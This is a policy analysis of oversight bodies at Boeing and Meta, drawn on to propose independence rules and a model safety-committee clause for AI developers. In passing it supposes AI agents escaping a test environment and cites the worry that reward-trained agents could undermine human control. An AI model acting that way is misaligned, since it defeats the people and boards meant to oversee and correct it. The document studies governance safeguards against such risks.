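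The panel also criticised the FAA. FAA employees described cases in which their managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit member and the FAA's own oversight team without consulting either. In *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both.

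Congress allowed the FAA to act on the panel's findings without waiting for an accident. After reviewing them, the FAA may limit, suspend or terminate Boeing's authorisation, and may require the company to correct specified faults before getting it back.

### Withdrawing tasks and returning them

The FAA has never withdrawn Boeing's whole authorisation, but it has taken smaller steps. Full withdrawal would leave the FAA to do the work of more than 1,000 people, so a threat to do it would not be very credible.

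| Date | What the FAA did |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | Stopped Boeing from issuing final airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX |
| February 2022 | Did the same for the 787, after production defects |
| May 2022 | Renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years instead of five |
| January 2024 | Capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month |
| May 2025 | Renewed the authorisation for another three years |
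| September 2025 | Let Boeing issue certificates for both models in alternate weeks |
| October 2025 | Raised the production cap to 42 a month |
| July 2026 | Let Boeing issue all the certificates again |

An airworthiness certificate confirms that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to operate. By January 2024, FAA staff, rather than Boeing employees, had been issuing these certificates for every new 737 MAX for more than four years. That month, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. FAA staff had certified the aircraft, but having public officials do this last step did not help, because the cabin wall hid the place where the bolts were missing.

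The FAA had nearly returned the task before the accident. It moved to do so in August 2023, according to View from the Wing, although the inspector general found that it had no objective criteria for the decision and relied on only three inspections for the 787. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2024) later made 16 recommendations on the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production and reported that the agency still struggled to handle allegations of undue pressure.

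The production cap tied Boeing's growth to its safety record, as the asset cap did at Wells Fargo. The production cap had little effect at first, since Boeing was building fewer than the permitted 38 aircraft a month for most of 2024. It mattered more in 2025, when the company had recovered enough to want a higher rate and needed the FAA's consent.

When the FAA began returning the authority to issue airworthiness certificates, it and Boeing issued them in alternating weeks from 29 September 2025, an arrangement close to an experiment (Le Journal de l'Aviation, *La FAA rend à Boeing l’autorité de certifier la navigabilité*, 2026). The FAA (2026) then announced that eight months of data had shown comparable production quality whoever issued the certificates, and it returned the task to Boeing in full on 20 July 2026. These data are a much better basis for the decision than three inspections,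 but the announcement contains no figures, and similar results could also mean that both sides overlooked the same faults. The FAA continues to inspect the factories, and its administrator, Bryan Bedford, says inspectors will spend more time on earlier stages of production, where they might see a missing bolt.

Another advantage of the three-year renewals is that the FAA must decide again in 2028 whether Boeing deserves the authorisation, even if nobody has proved new misconduct by then.

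### Shareholders and Boeing's board

Delaware law gives shareholders another way to challenge weak oversight. Under the Caremark doctrine, named after a 1996 case, directors must try in good faith to set up a system that informs the board about the company's central risks, and they must not consciously ignore the warnings it produces. Courts hold directors liable only for bad faith, so directors who tried but did the job poorly are usually not liable. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a case proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused fatal infections, because the alleged facts suggested that the board had no system for monitoring food safety.

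Boeing's shareholders made a similar argument about aircraft. In September 2021 a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, refused to dismiss their claims against the directors. The shareholders alleged that before the crashes no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not discuss it regularly, and managers had no set procedure for bringing safety problems to the board.

The parties settled two months later. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and the directors paid nothing themselves. Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation or product safety, to keep the jobs of chair and chief executive separate, and to give unit members an ombudsperson they could take concerns to.

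Before the settlement, the board had already created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee and separated the roles of chair and chief executive in 2019, and in 2020 it required the chair to be an independent director. It also let the company reclaim bonuses from executives whose negligence compromised safety. The lawsuit probably led to fewer changes than the crashes had, although it made some voluntary reforms mandatory. The new committee advised on executive pay, but the FAA panel calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4% of the 2022 annual bonus.

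OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so their directors owe the same duty as Boeing's. If AI agents escaped from a test environment and the board had no procedure for hearing about it, shareholders might have a Caremark claim. But they would be suing over harm to the company, usually after a disaster. Boeing's shareholders built their case on internal documents that Delaware law let them inspect, and the state narrowed that right in 2025.

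### The criminal case

In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors agreed to drop a fraud charge after three years if the company paid $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines, and improved its compliance programme. They did not require an outside monitor. The Alaska Airlines accident happened two days before the three years ended, and in May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement.

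Boeing then agreed to plead guilty and to be overseen for three years by a monitor chosen by the Justice Department. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected this deal in December 2024. He objected to a diversity provision for choosing the monitor and to the court's small role in the selection.

After the court objected to how officials would select the monitor, Boeing and the department reached a new deal in May 2025 that was easier on the company. It committed Boeing to more than $1.1 billion in penalties, compensation and safety spending, but required no guilty plea and replaced the monitor with a compliance consultant chosen by Boeing. O'Connor dismissed the charge that November at the prosecutors' request, although the department had not withdrawn its finding that Boeing broke the first agreement. He criticised the prosecutors for trusting Boeing to reform with a consultant of its own choosing.

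### The seven questions for unit members

Boeing nominates its unit members, but the FAA has 30 days to approve or reject each one and may not delegate that decision to the company. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA may also withdraw its approval at any time and for any reason it considers appropriate. The member can appeal within the agency but not to a court. These powers let the FAA reject or remove members who are too lenient with Boeing, but they do little to protect strict members, whom Boeing can still move to another job.

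Unlike independent directors, unit members must have a tie to the company. Each must be its employee, contractor or consultant, or work for one of its suppliers. The FAA checks their technical knowledge, enforcement record and character, but none of the qualifications listed in the statute concerns owning shares in Boeing.

Pay is the weakest point because Boeing sets it. A rule for an AI developer could let the regulator set delegated employees' pay, or at least review any pay cut, transfer or dismissal.

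Unit members can learn far more about an aircraft than a visiting inspector, though some engineers told the panel that they could not exchange information openly during design. Before the crashes, the larger problem was that the FAA did not learn what unit members knew. The right to contact the FAA freely helps, but an employee who fears losing a promotion may not use it.

According to the panel, the unit had enough people and facilities in 2024, but experienced members were leaving and Boeing was not replacing them fast enough. The FAA was also losing experienced staff from its oversight of the unit.

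Unit members can refuse an approval that Boeing needs, which is more power than most internal auditors have. The FAA delegates this power from its authority to certify aircraft, so it depends on the FAA's willingness to back a refusal when Boeing complains to senior officials. American regulators could not delegate an equivalent power over AI models unless they had the authority to license them.

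## Meta's privacy committee and Oversight Board

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to create a privacy committee of its board of directors after the company broke an earlier settlement. Meta voluntarily set up a separate Oversight Board of outside experts to rule on disputed posts. Unlike Boeing's delegated engineers, neither body acts for a regulator.

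### How a broken order led to a stricter one

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook (now Meta) of deceiving users about who could see their data. Facebook settled, and a 2012 consent order required it to stop misrepresenting its privacy practices, run a privacy programme and get an outside assessment every two years.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018. The firm, which advised political campaigns, had used a personality quiz to collect the data of millions of Facebook users. The FTC investigated and alleged three breaches of the 2012 order. According to the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), Facebook had misled users about how much control they had over their data, misled them about what it gave to outside companies, and failed to run an adequate privacy programme.

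The earlier order gave the FTC much of its leverage. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it could ask a court for up to $42,530 for each violation of an order. Without admitting the allegations, Facebook agreed in July 2019 to pay $5 billion, about 23% of its 2018 profit, and to accept stricter terms. A judge approved the settlement in April 2020, and the new order lasts at least 20 years.

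### The privacy committee

Every member of the privacy committee must be an independent director who understands privacy and compliance. Executives and employees are ineligible, as is anyone whose relationships a separate nominating committee believes would interfere with independent judgment. The nominating committee also consists only of independent directors. The full board can appoint or remove privacy committee members only if the nominating committee recommends it.

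Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls most of the shareholder votes, so he could ordinarily remove any director. The FTC therefore made Facebook amend its corporate charter. Shareholders now need two-thirds of the voting power to remove a privacy committee member for good-faith committee work or on a pretext. Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019), the FTC majority that approved the settlement, point out in *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons and Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips* that this is more than Zuckerberg controls.

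This protection has two gaps. It covers removal but not re-election, and Meta's directors stand for election every year, so Zuckerberg could use his votes to elect someone else when a member's term ends. It also does not cover the nominating committee, whose members decide who may join the privacy committee.

Every quarter, managers must brief the privacy committee on compliance and material risks, and the committee meets the outside assessor without managers present. These private meetings give directors a second source of information, whereas Wells Fargo's directors had relied on the division under scrutiny for their figures. Meta also cannot remove the officers who run the privacy programme from those posts without a majority vote of the committee.

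The order does not give the committee its own staff, its own budget or explicit power to block a product. Before each launch, Meta must review the privacy risks. If the risks are material, it must also write down which safeguards it rejected and why. Summaries of these reviews go to the chief executive and the assessor, and to the FTC on request, but Meta does not need the committee's approval to launch.

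### The assessor and the chief executive's signature

The 2012 order had also required an outside assessor. Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, notes that PricewaterhouseCoopers was assessing Facebook's privacy programme while the violations took place. He doubts that assessors can be independent of the companies that pay them.

Meta still chooses the assessor under the 2020 order, but the committee and an FTC official must approve the choice. The assessor may not base findings primarily on managers' assurances and must explain what evidence supports each conclusion. The FTC can demand the assessor's working documents, and the assessor cannot withhold them as trade secrets.

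Zuckerberg must certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order, and every year that the company complies with the whole order. He risks civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. But he may rely on his own knowledge, written assurances from staff and summaries of the privacy reviews, so he could honestly sign an incorrect certificate if someone had hidden a problem from him. The requirement may do more good among the staff who give him those assurances, because they have to sign them too.

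When Meta confirms that an outside company misused the data of 500 or more users, it must also report the incident within 30 days. A similar written definition of a reportable incident for AI developers would reduce the chance of a gap like the one between the incidents OpenAI disclosed publicly and those it reported to California.

### The two dissents

Two of the five commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, voted against the settlement. Chopra argued that it did not change the company's structure or the advertising business that had given it a reason to break the first order. He said the settlement "ratifies Facebook's governance structure instead of changing it", in a passage quoted in Open Markets Institute's *After the FTC Fails to Fix Facebook*. He wrote that Facebook could still decide how much data to collect "as long as it creates a paper trail". He also objected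 that the FTC had given Facebook's officers and directors immunity without citing any evidence that justified it.

Slaughter wanted to sue both Facebook and Zuckerberg, according to MIT Technology Review, and worried that the public would learn little about whether the company was complying.

Simons and colleagues replied that the FTC would have got less from a trial. It could not have proved that Facebook's board structure was illegal, so a judge would probably not have ordered any change to it. This is a good answer to Slaughter, and it applies to AI developers too. Rob Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI may face the same limit, and if it does, a settlement would be his most likely way to get a stronger safety committee. The FTC, which opened an inquiry into AI developers in 2026, could also try to negotiate one. The reply is a less convincing answer to Chopra, because a committee that oversees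 a privacy programme has little influence over how the company makes money.

### The attempt to tighten the order

In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had also broken the 2020 order. The assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, according to a summary by JD Supra. The FTC also alleged that some app developers had kept access to user data until mid-2020, after Facebook had promised to cut them off. The published allegations are heavily redacted, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the gaps were or what the privacy committee did about them. If the allegation is right, the second assessor was more useful to the FTC than the first.

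The FTC proposed to ban Meta from making money from the data of users under 18, limit its use of facial recognition, and stop it launching new products until the assessor confirmed that the privacy programme had no weaknesses. The last proposal would have given an outsider the power to delay launches, which the directors on the privacy committee do not have. All three commissioners then in office voted to start the process. Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data* reports that one of them, Alvaro Bedoya, doubted that the ban on making money from minors' data was closely enough related to the earlier violations.

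The FTC relies on a statute that lets it modify its own orders when facts or law have changed or the public interest requires it. Meta argues that the 2020 terms belong to a court settlement, which only the court can change. It has brought a separate constitutional challenge to the proceeding.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | FTC proposes the changes |
| January 2024 | Commissioners decide that they have authority to reopen consent orders |
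| March 2024 | Appeals court refuses to halt the proceeding on constitutional grounds |
| November 2024 | Meta argues its case before the commissioners |
| May 2025 | Appeals court revives Meta's challenge over who can change the settlement |
| July 2025 | Judge pauses the constitutional case to wait for the other one |
| April 2026 | Government asks the trial court to let the FTC continue |
| November 2026 | Meta tells the court that it alone has jurisdiction |

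Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*, reports the last of these steps, taken on 12 November. Three and a half years after the FTC proposed the changes, the parties were still arguing about who could make them. According to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026), the government argues that Meta knew when it settled that the FTC could modify orders. An explicit clause on who could change the terms, and on what grounds, might have avoided much of this dispute.

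In August 2026 a judge approved a settlement between Meta and the attorneys general of 29 states over harm to children and teenagers. Meta and a committee of the states will jointly select an auditor, who will publish a summary of each report, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026). The published summaries address Slaughter's complaint about transparency, and the joint selection partly addresses Chopra's complaint about paid assessors.

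### The Oversight Board

Meta announced the Oversight Board's charter in 2019, and the Board took its first cases in 2020. Users can appeal to it when Meta removes a post or leaves one up, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board chooses which cases to hear.

Meta funds the Board through a trust and cannot take back money it has put in. Under the charter, Meta chose the first co-chairs, and Meta and the co-chairs then chose the other original members together. A committee of the Board now selects new members, and the trustees formally appoint them for three-year terms. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how the member decided a case.

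The trust protects the Board's existing money but not its future funding. In 2024 Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three years. In May 2026 it added $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. That is less than half of what it had promised for a single year. Meta had reportedly considered abandoning the Board, according to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*. Members who expect the Board to need another grant may hesitate to anger Meta, even if it cannot dismiss them.

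The Board's decisions bind Meta on whether a particular post or account stays up, unless following them would break the law. Its recommendations on broader policy are advisory, though Meta has to respond to them publicly. The best-known case involved both a binding decision and policy recommendations. In May 2021 the Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol. But it objected to the suspension's indefinite length and gave the company six months to set a proper penalty, and Facebook chose a two-year suspension.

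By July 2026 the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By its own count, Meta had adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. This figure may overstate the Board's influence because it includes partial adoption and counts a small change to a notice the same as a new policy.

Meta made some of its largest policy changes without the Board's approval. In January 2025 Zuckerberg replaced the company's US fact-checking programme with user-written "community notes" and relaxed rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. Three months later the Board criticised Meta for acting "hastily", but it had no power to reverse the policy. In October 2026 the Board's co-chairs issued a statement about Meta's handling of the Brazilian elections and of an Instagram account linked to "No Kings", a protest movement against Trump. *Oversight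 board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that Meta blamed technical glitches for the removals.

### Could AI companies copy the Oversight Board?

Two members of the Board think AI companies should set up something similar. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, argue that legislation is necessary but too slow to keep up with the technology. They want frontier developers to create independent bodies that decide specific cases and publish their reasons. Such a body would have:

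- funding that the company cannot withdraw
- members from around the world, with fixed, staggered terms, whom nobody can remove without cause
- a defined remit that can adapt as the company's problems change
- a clear division between binding decisions and advice, with a public response from the company to both

It would also need standards that the company could not change for convenience. The Oversight Board uses international human rights law as well as Meta's own rules. Yoshino and Lemos say Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose governing agreement is not public, lacks these features. They work for the Board and have a stake in promoting it as a model, but they also call it "far from perfect" and accept that moderating content differs from governing AI.

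That difference is a serious objection to their proposal. The Board usually rules after Meta has acted, and Meta can restore a wrongly deleted post for almost no money. A developer that stopped a training run could lose a great deal of money and its lead over competitors, so Meta's obedience on individual posts is weak evidence that a developer would obey an order to stop. Timing is also a problem, because the Board's rules have allowed about 90 days for an ordinary case, with a faster track for urgent ones, and in that time a developer could be close to releasing its next major model. If the developer released the model's weights before the ruling, the ruling could not undo the release.

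Members of an AI board would also need to understand secret technical evidence, and publishing their full reasons could reveal a dangerous capability or a security weakness. They would have no body of law to apply that is as well established as human rights law.

Yoshino and Lemos could reply that they are recommending the Board's structure rather than its caseload. Protected funding and fixed terms would help any oversight body, including one that could halt training. A slower body could still be useful for reviewing decisions after the fact. For example, it could have examined whether OpenAI followed its own policy when it resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July 2026, and published an answer that managers did not write, although another body would have had to stop the tests.

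### The seven questions for both bodies

| Question | Privacy committee | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members? | Meta's board, if the independent nominating committee recommends it | Trustees, after a committee of the Board selects candidates |
| Who can remove them? | Shareholders, by a two-thirds vote if the reason is their committee work | Trustees, but not because of a ruling |
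| Which ties disqualify? | A job at Meta; other ties if the nominating committee objects | Actual or perceived conflicts of interest |
| Who pays? | Meta pays its directors; the order sets no terms | The trust, with Meta's money |
| What information? | Quarterly briefings and private meetings with the assessor | Case material and Meta's answers to questions |
| What staff? | None under the order | Its own staff, whom the trust funds |
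| Can it stop a decision? | No explicit power over products; can block a change of assessor | Yes for individual posts and accounts; only advice on policy |

The Oversight Board is more independent of Zuckerberg's votes than the privacy committee is, and it has its own staff. The privacy committee has better access to what happens inside the company, and the FTC can go to court if Meta ignores the order that created the committee. Meta chose what the Oversight Board could decide and kept the policy decisions that affect the most users.

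## How a rule could define independence

Every oversight body in the cases so far falls short on at least one of the seven questions, though rarely on the same ones.

| Body | Who appoints? | Who can remove? | Which ties disqualify? | Who pays? | What information? | What staff? | Can it stop a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SSC | Foundation's board, presumably | Same board | Chair may not be a company director | Unspecified | Chair attends company board meetings | None known | Yes, releases |
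| Anthropic's trust | Trustees, consulting Anthropic | One-year terms; founders and employees can override the trust | Equity in Anthropic | Unclear | Notice of major corporate changes | None known | No; it elects directors |
| White House Accord committee | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Auditors' and internal teams' reports | Unspecified | Unclear |
| Listed company's audit committee | Board | Board or shareholders | Fees from the company; control of it | Company, at a level the committee sets for advisers | Auditor's reports; employee complaints | Own advisers | Only the auditor's appointment |
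| Large bank's audit committee | Board | Board; supervisor can seek removal | Recent jobs, fees, family ties, large customers | Bank | Examiners' findings reach the board | Own lawyers | No |
| Nuclear quality assurance staff | Managers | Managers | None financial | Operator | Own audits and inspections | Full-time employees | Recommends and verifies fixes |
| Boeing's unit members | Boeing, with FAA approval | FAA; Boeing can reassign them | Conflicting duties | Boeing | Direct access to designs | Own unit | Yes, by refusing approval |
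| Meta's privacy committee | Board, on independent directors' advice | Two-thirds shareholder vote, if over committee work | Job at Meta; others by judgment | Meta | Briefings; private meetings with assessor | None guaranteed | Not products |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Trustees, from the Board's choices | Trustees, but not over a ruling | Conflicts of interest | Trust, with Meta's money | Case files; Meta's answers | Own staff | Individual posts only |

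Boeing is the only case in which an outside authority approves each member in advance. At Boeing and at nuclear plants, the people who see the work most closely depend on the company for their careers. Most of the outsiders have no guaranteed staff.

Many AI developers would start with very little independent oversight. At most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues scored, the chief executive kept wide discretion over releases.

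### Who judges independence

The SEC's Rule 10A-3 disqualifies an audit committee member who accepts a consulting fee, whatever the board thinks of it, while the California Attorney General's MOU lets the board of OpenAI's company decide whether a director's outside interests could compromise the director's judgment.

OpenAI's *Our structure* lists seven Foundation directors as independent. Not For Private Gain (2026) found that three of them have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot service Poe is a major OpenAI customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. These ties don't show that any director has put business first, and OpenAI's description may well be consistent with the MOU.

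A board that decides for itself who is independent can consider ties that the drafters of a fixed list did not foresee. For example, Sam Altman has invested in Helion Energy, an OpenAI partner. An outside director with the same investment would receive no fee from OpenAI and could pass Rule 10A-3. A fixed list can also exclude a good candidate over a trivial tie. But directors have little reason to be strict with colleagues they know and like, and Enron's board had this same discretion.

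Under the bank rules, a bank's board both applies fixed tests and records its reasons for an examiner to read. An AI rule could go slightly further. It could let the developer's board exclude a candidate who passed the tests but never admit one who failed, and it could let a regulator reject a candidate over a tie the tests don't list.

Members' ties can also change during a term. According to the eCFR, exchanges may let an audit committee member who loses independence for reasons outside their control stay until the next annual meeting or for a year, whichever comes first. An AI developer could make several major releases in a year, so a limit of ninety days, during which the member could not vote, would be more sensible.

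The MOU also requires directors who sit on both OpenAI boards to attend yearly training on their duties to each, but the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give that training.

### Testing ties at AI developers

The tests below are proposals. The figure for the 5% limits comes from the bank rules, and the three-year waiting period matches both those rules and the New York Stock Exchange's.

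| Tie | A member fails if | Wait after the tie ends |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | The member, a spouse or a dependent child owns shares, options or profit rights in the developer or a direct rival, except through a diversified fund | None |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | The member works for a company that provides over 5% of the developer's computing or earns over 5% of its revenue from the developer, or manages a fund that mainly owns AI data centres | Three years |
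| Large customers | The member runs a company whose main product relies on the developer's models, or that gets prices or access other customers cannot get | One year |
| Donations | The member leads an organisation that gets over 5% of its income from the developer, its founders or their foundations | Three years |
| Research funding | Over 5% of the budget of the member's research group or department comes from the developer, including computing credits | One year |
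| Former employment | The member worked for the developer as an employee or contractor | Three years |

A rule would need to require candidates to sell their shares in the developer, rather than just wait a set period after leaving, because someone who left years ago may still own shares worth a fortune. Shares in a listed company are easy to sell once any lock-up period ends. A candidate with OpenAI shares might have to wait for a sale that the company organises, which would give its managers some influence over who qualifies as independent.

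A customer's independence is harder to test. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* reports that Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, will chair OpenAI's audit committee. The rules for banks exclude a customer whose departure would do material harm, but OpenAI could probably survive losing BNY's business. The greater worry is that a customer needs good terms from OpenAI, so the proposed test is based on those terms. It would probably exclude Taylor and D'Angelo, but Vince would pass if BNY bought on ordinary terms.

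A ban on all donations to candidates' employers would exclude too many people. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. That stock would be worth tens of billions of dollars, enough to fund many organisations that employ suitable candidates. Research funding raises the same difficulty. Zico Kolter directed Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department when he joined OpenAI's board, so he would have had to report any OpenAI money the department received.

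Companies would need time to replace members, so a rule could start with a shorter look-back period. FindLaw's *SEC Expected to Approve Final NYSE Corporate Governance Listing Standards* explains that the New York Stock Exchange looked back only one year during the first year of its rules. A waiting period should also apply after a member leaves, because the hope of a job at the developer can influence someone as much as a past job there. A year would be enough to make it harder for the developer to promise such a job.

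### Independence and expertise

Paul Christiano joined the SSC in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so a three-year bar on former employees would not exclude him, but a lifetime bar would. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He therefore appears to be the second Foundation-only director that the two states required. He fits the Delaware Department of Justice's wording, but California's refers to a "current" director, which might mean someone already on the board in October 2025.

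Supporters of strict independence can point out that Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings. He may have to judge safeguards built on his own ideas, and no test of financial ties would detect that. Former employees may also have friends at the company whose work they would have to criticise. One such member has a lot of influence on a committee of four or five.

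Those who favour expertise can point to Christiano's (2026) *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, in which he argues that training AI agents to maximise reward could lead them to undermine human control. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Few complete outsiders could make that criticism in enough technical detail to change a decision. The research on audit committees also supported expertise more consistently than independence alone.

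Experts are scarce enough that one appointment can weaken another safeguard. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's committee, also advises the federal AI testing centre. He will now recuse himself there from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations, so the government loses some of his expertise.

A rule should be strict about current financial interests and more lenient about past jobs. It could require at least one member who can judge model tests, just as larger banks need financial expertise on their audit committees. Experts who don't meet the independence criteria could still attend without a vote. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) reports that Microsoft's internal AI ethics committee regularly invites engineers to its working groups.

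### Stopping a decision or reporting it

The power to stop decisions matters most before an irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights. The SSC's two formal delays suggest that managers will sometimes accept this power. But part-time members may hesitate to use it when a mistaken halt could make the company lose its lead over competitors.

Reporting a danger to an outside authority is easier. Members do not have to be certain, and managers cannot keep the problem inside the company. Reporting helps less if the authority lacks the staff or legal power to act, as most AI regulators in the United States do. Managers may also tell the committee less if they expect every doubt to reach a regulator.

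Even binding authority can be weak if it rests on a contract. Schuett and colleagues note that a company can give an outside board binding authority by contract, but the worst legal consequence of ignoring the board is liability for breach of contract. A developer in close competition with others might decide to ignore the board and pay damages.

Members with neither power can still resign. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, quit after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. The resignations drew attention to the dispute but effectively ended the board. A right to report would have let members object publicly and stay.

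The power to halt a decision and the power to report to a regulator work better together. If a committee could halt a decision for 30 days, staff would have time to repeat a test, and a mistaken halt would do less harm than one with no time limit. Reporting the halt to a regulator would make it harder for managers to wait out the 30 days and carry on as before.

### Part-time members and permanent staff

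Schuett and colleagues found no outside ethics board whose members had to work full-time. Axon's board held two official meetings a year and paid members $5,000 annually plus $5,000 per meeting. Part-time seats make it easier to recruit senior people, who also don't depend on the position. Full-time members would understand the company better, but they might come to depend on the salary and see the company's problems as its managers do.

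Part-time members are slow, however. Meta's Oversight Board normally gives at least two days' notice of a remote meeting, with an exception for emergencies. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. Schuett and colleagues also advise boards to check managers' reports against other sources, which takes staff. They expect internal auditors and outside reviewers to be the most objective sources.

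Critics of a large permanent staff can argue that it would duplicate the work of the developer's safety teams. Those teams might also test less thoroughly if they expected the committee to catch their mistakes. The cost would also weigh more heavily on smaller developers. The Oversight Board's budget was once about $20 million a year, which would be 4% of revenue at a developer earning $500 million but trivial at OpenAI or Anthropic.

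An oversight body of part-time members with a small permanent staff seems the best compromise. The staff could follow up warnings and check samples of the developer's tests. The developer should pay several years of the body's budget in advance, so that it can't cut the money after an unwelcome finding.

### A model clause

A rule based on these choices might read as follows:

> 1. A covered developer must have a safety committee of at least three members, one of them expert in testing AI models.
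> 2. Every member must pass the fixed tests for outside ties. Serving members nominate their successors, and the regulator may reject a nominee within 30 days.
> 3. Members serve a single three-year term. The developer may remove a member early only for misconduct or incapacity, and only with the regulator's consent.
> 4. In safety decisions, members must put public safety before profit.
> 5. The committee sets a reasonable budget, which the developer must pay, and hires its own staff and evaluators.
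> 6. The committee may see any record, system or test result and question any employee in private.
> 7. The committee may halt any training, test, internal use or release for 30 days. The full board then decides and sends the regulator its reasons.
> 8. The committee must report to the regulator, within 72 hours, every halt, every refusal of information and every serious risk left unfixed.

The first members have no predecessors to nominate them, so someone else must choose them. Google closed an AI advisory council in 2019, a week after announcing it, following protests over two of the people it had chosen. Schuett and colleagues recommend a formation committee with enough time and expertise to choose well.

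Anthropic has two bodies to test, the trust and the board's safety and risk committee.

| Part | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's safety and risk committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Size and expertise | Meets | Fails; two members | Meets on size; testing expertise unclear |
| 2. Ties and nomination | Ties unclear; fails on nomination | Ties unclear; fails on nomination | Bars equity and chooses successors; no regulator can reject them |
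| 3. Term and removal | Fails | Fails | Fails; one-year terms |
| 4. Safety before profit | Largely meets; only the mission counts | Fails; directors balance several interests | Largely meets; serves the mission |
| 5. Budget and staff | No budget of its own; right to company resources | Unclear | Unclear |
| 6. Information | Partly meets | Unclear | Appears to fail |
| 7. Power to halt | Meets for releases; unclear for tests and training | Unclear | Fails |
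| 8. Reports to a regulator | Fails | No known duty | No known duty |

OpenAI's result on ties is uncertain partly because of D'Angelo, who was on the SSC when Kolter joined it in 2024. If he is still a member, the customer test would probably exclude him. The SSC's power over releases is stronger than the one in part 7 because it has no 30-day limit, so a rule should let developers keep stricter arrangements.

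Anthropic would have to change more. NDTV Profit reports that the company's directors must balance shareholders' interests against its mission and the people its conduct affects. Part 3's protection for a strong director on the safety committee would also stop the trust from quickly replacing a weak one.

### Corporate law and controlling founders

American courts generally apply the law of a company's state of incorporation to its internal affairs, including the composition of its board. OpenAI's company and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so they could challenge a California or New York law that contained this clause. Congress could avoid the problem by passing a federal law, as it did for audit committees.

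Under section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, the board directs the company unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. OpenAI put its mission-only rule in its charter for this reason. Other developers would probably need similar charter amendments before a committee could put safety ahead of shareholders or bind the full board, even for 30 days. Some foreign laws limit what a board can delegate. Rule 10A-3 accepts advisory powers where a company's home law allows nothing stronger, and an AI rule might have to do the same.

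A controlling founder is a harder problem, because a director can pass every independence test and still owe the seat to the founder's votes. Under Part 2, the founder would no longer make nominations, but shareholders would still elect the directors, so a founder with a majority of the votes could reject nominees until an agreeable one appeared. Part 7 returns the final decision to the full board. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, chairs its board, according to Financial Express.

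Lawmakers could let shareholders other than the founder elect the committee. That would protect investors from the founder, but investors may want faster releases than the founder does. A better option is to let the regulator fill a seat if shareholders reject two qualified nominees. Founders would object strongly to a government appointee on their board, and Congress has not imposed one on any AI developer.

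Founders' control may also end. The Standard reports that once most of Anthropic's founders have left and their special voting share is gone, its directors will serve staggered three-year terms. Only about a third of the seats would then come up for election each year, so new shareholders could not quickly replace a safety committee they disliked.

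## Whether requirements should rise with capability, revenue or something else

The model clause is too demanding for a very small firm, so lawmakers would have to decide which companies count as a "covered developer". They could base this on the computing power behind a developer's models, what those models can do in tests, revenue, research spending, or how the company uses AI internally.

### Training compute

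Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is only indirect evidence of danger. Its main advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, so a regulator can act before the model exists. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives this as the main reason laws use compute, but accepts that it identifies dangerous systems imperfectly.

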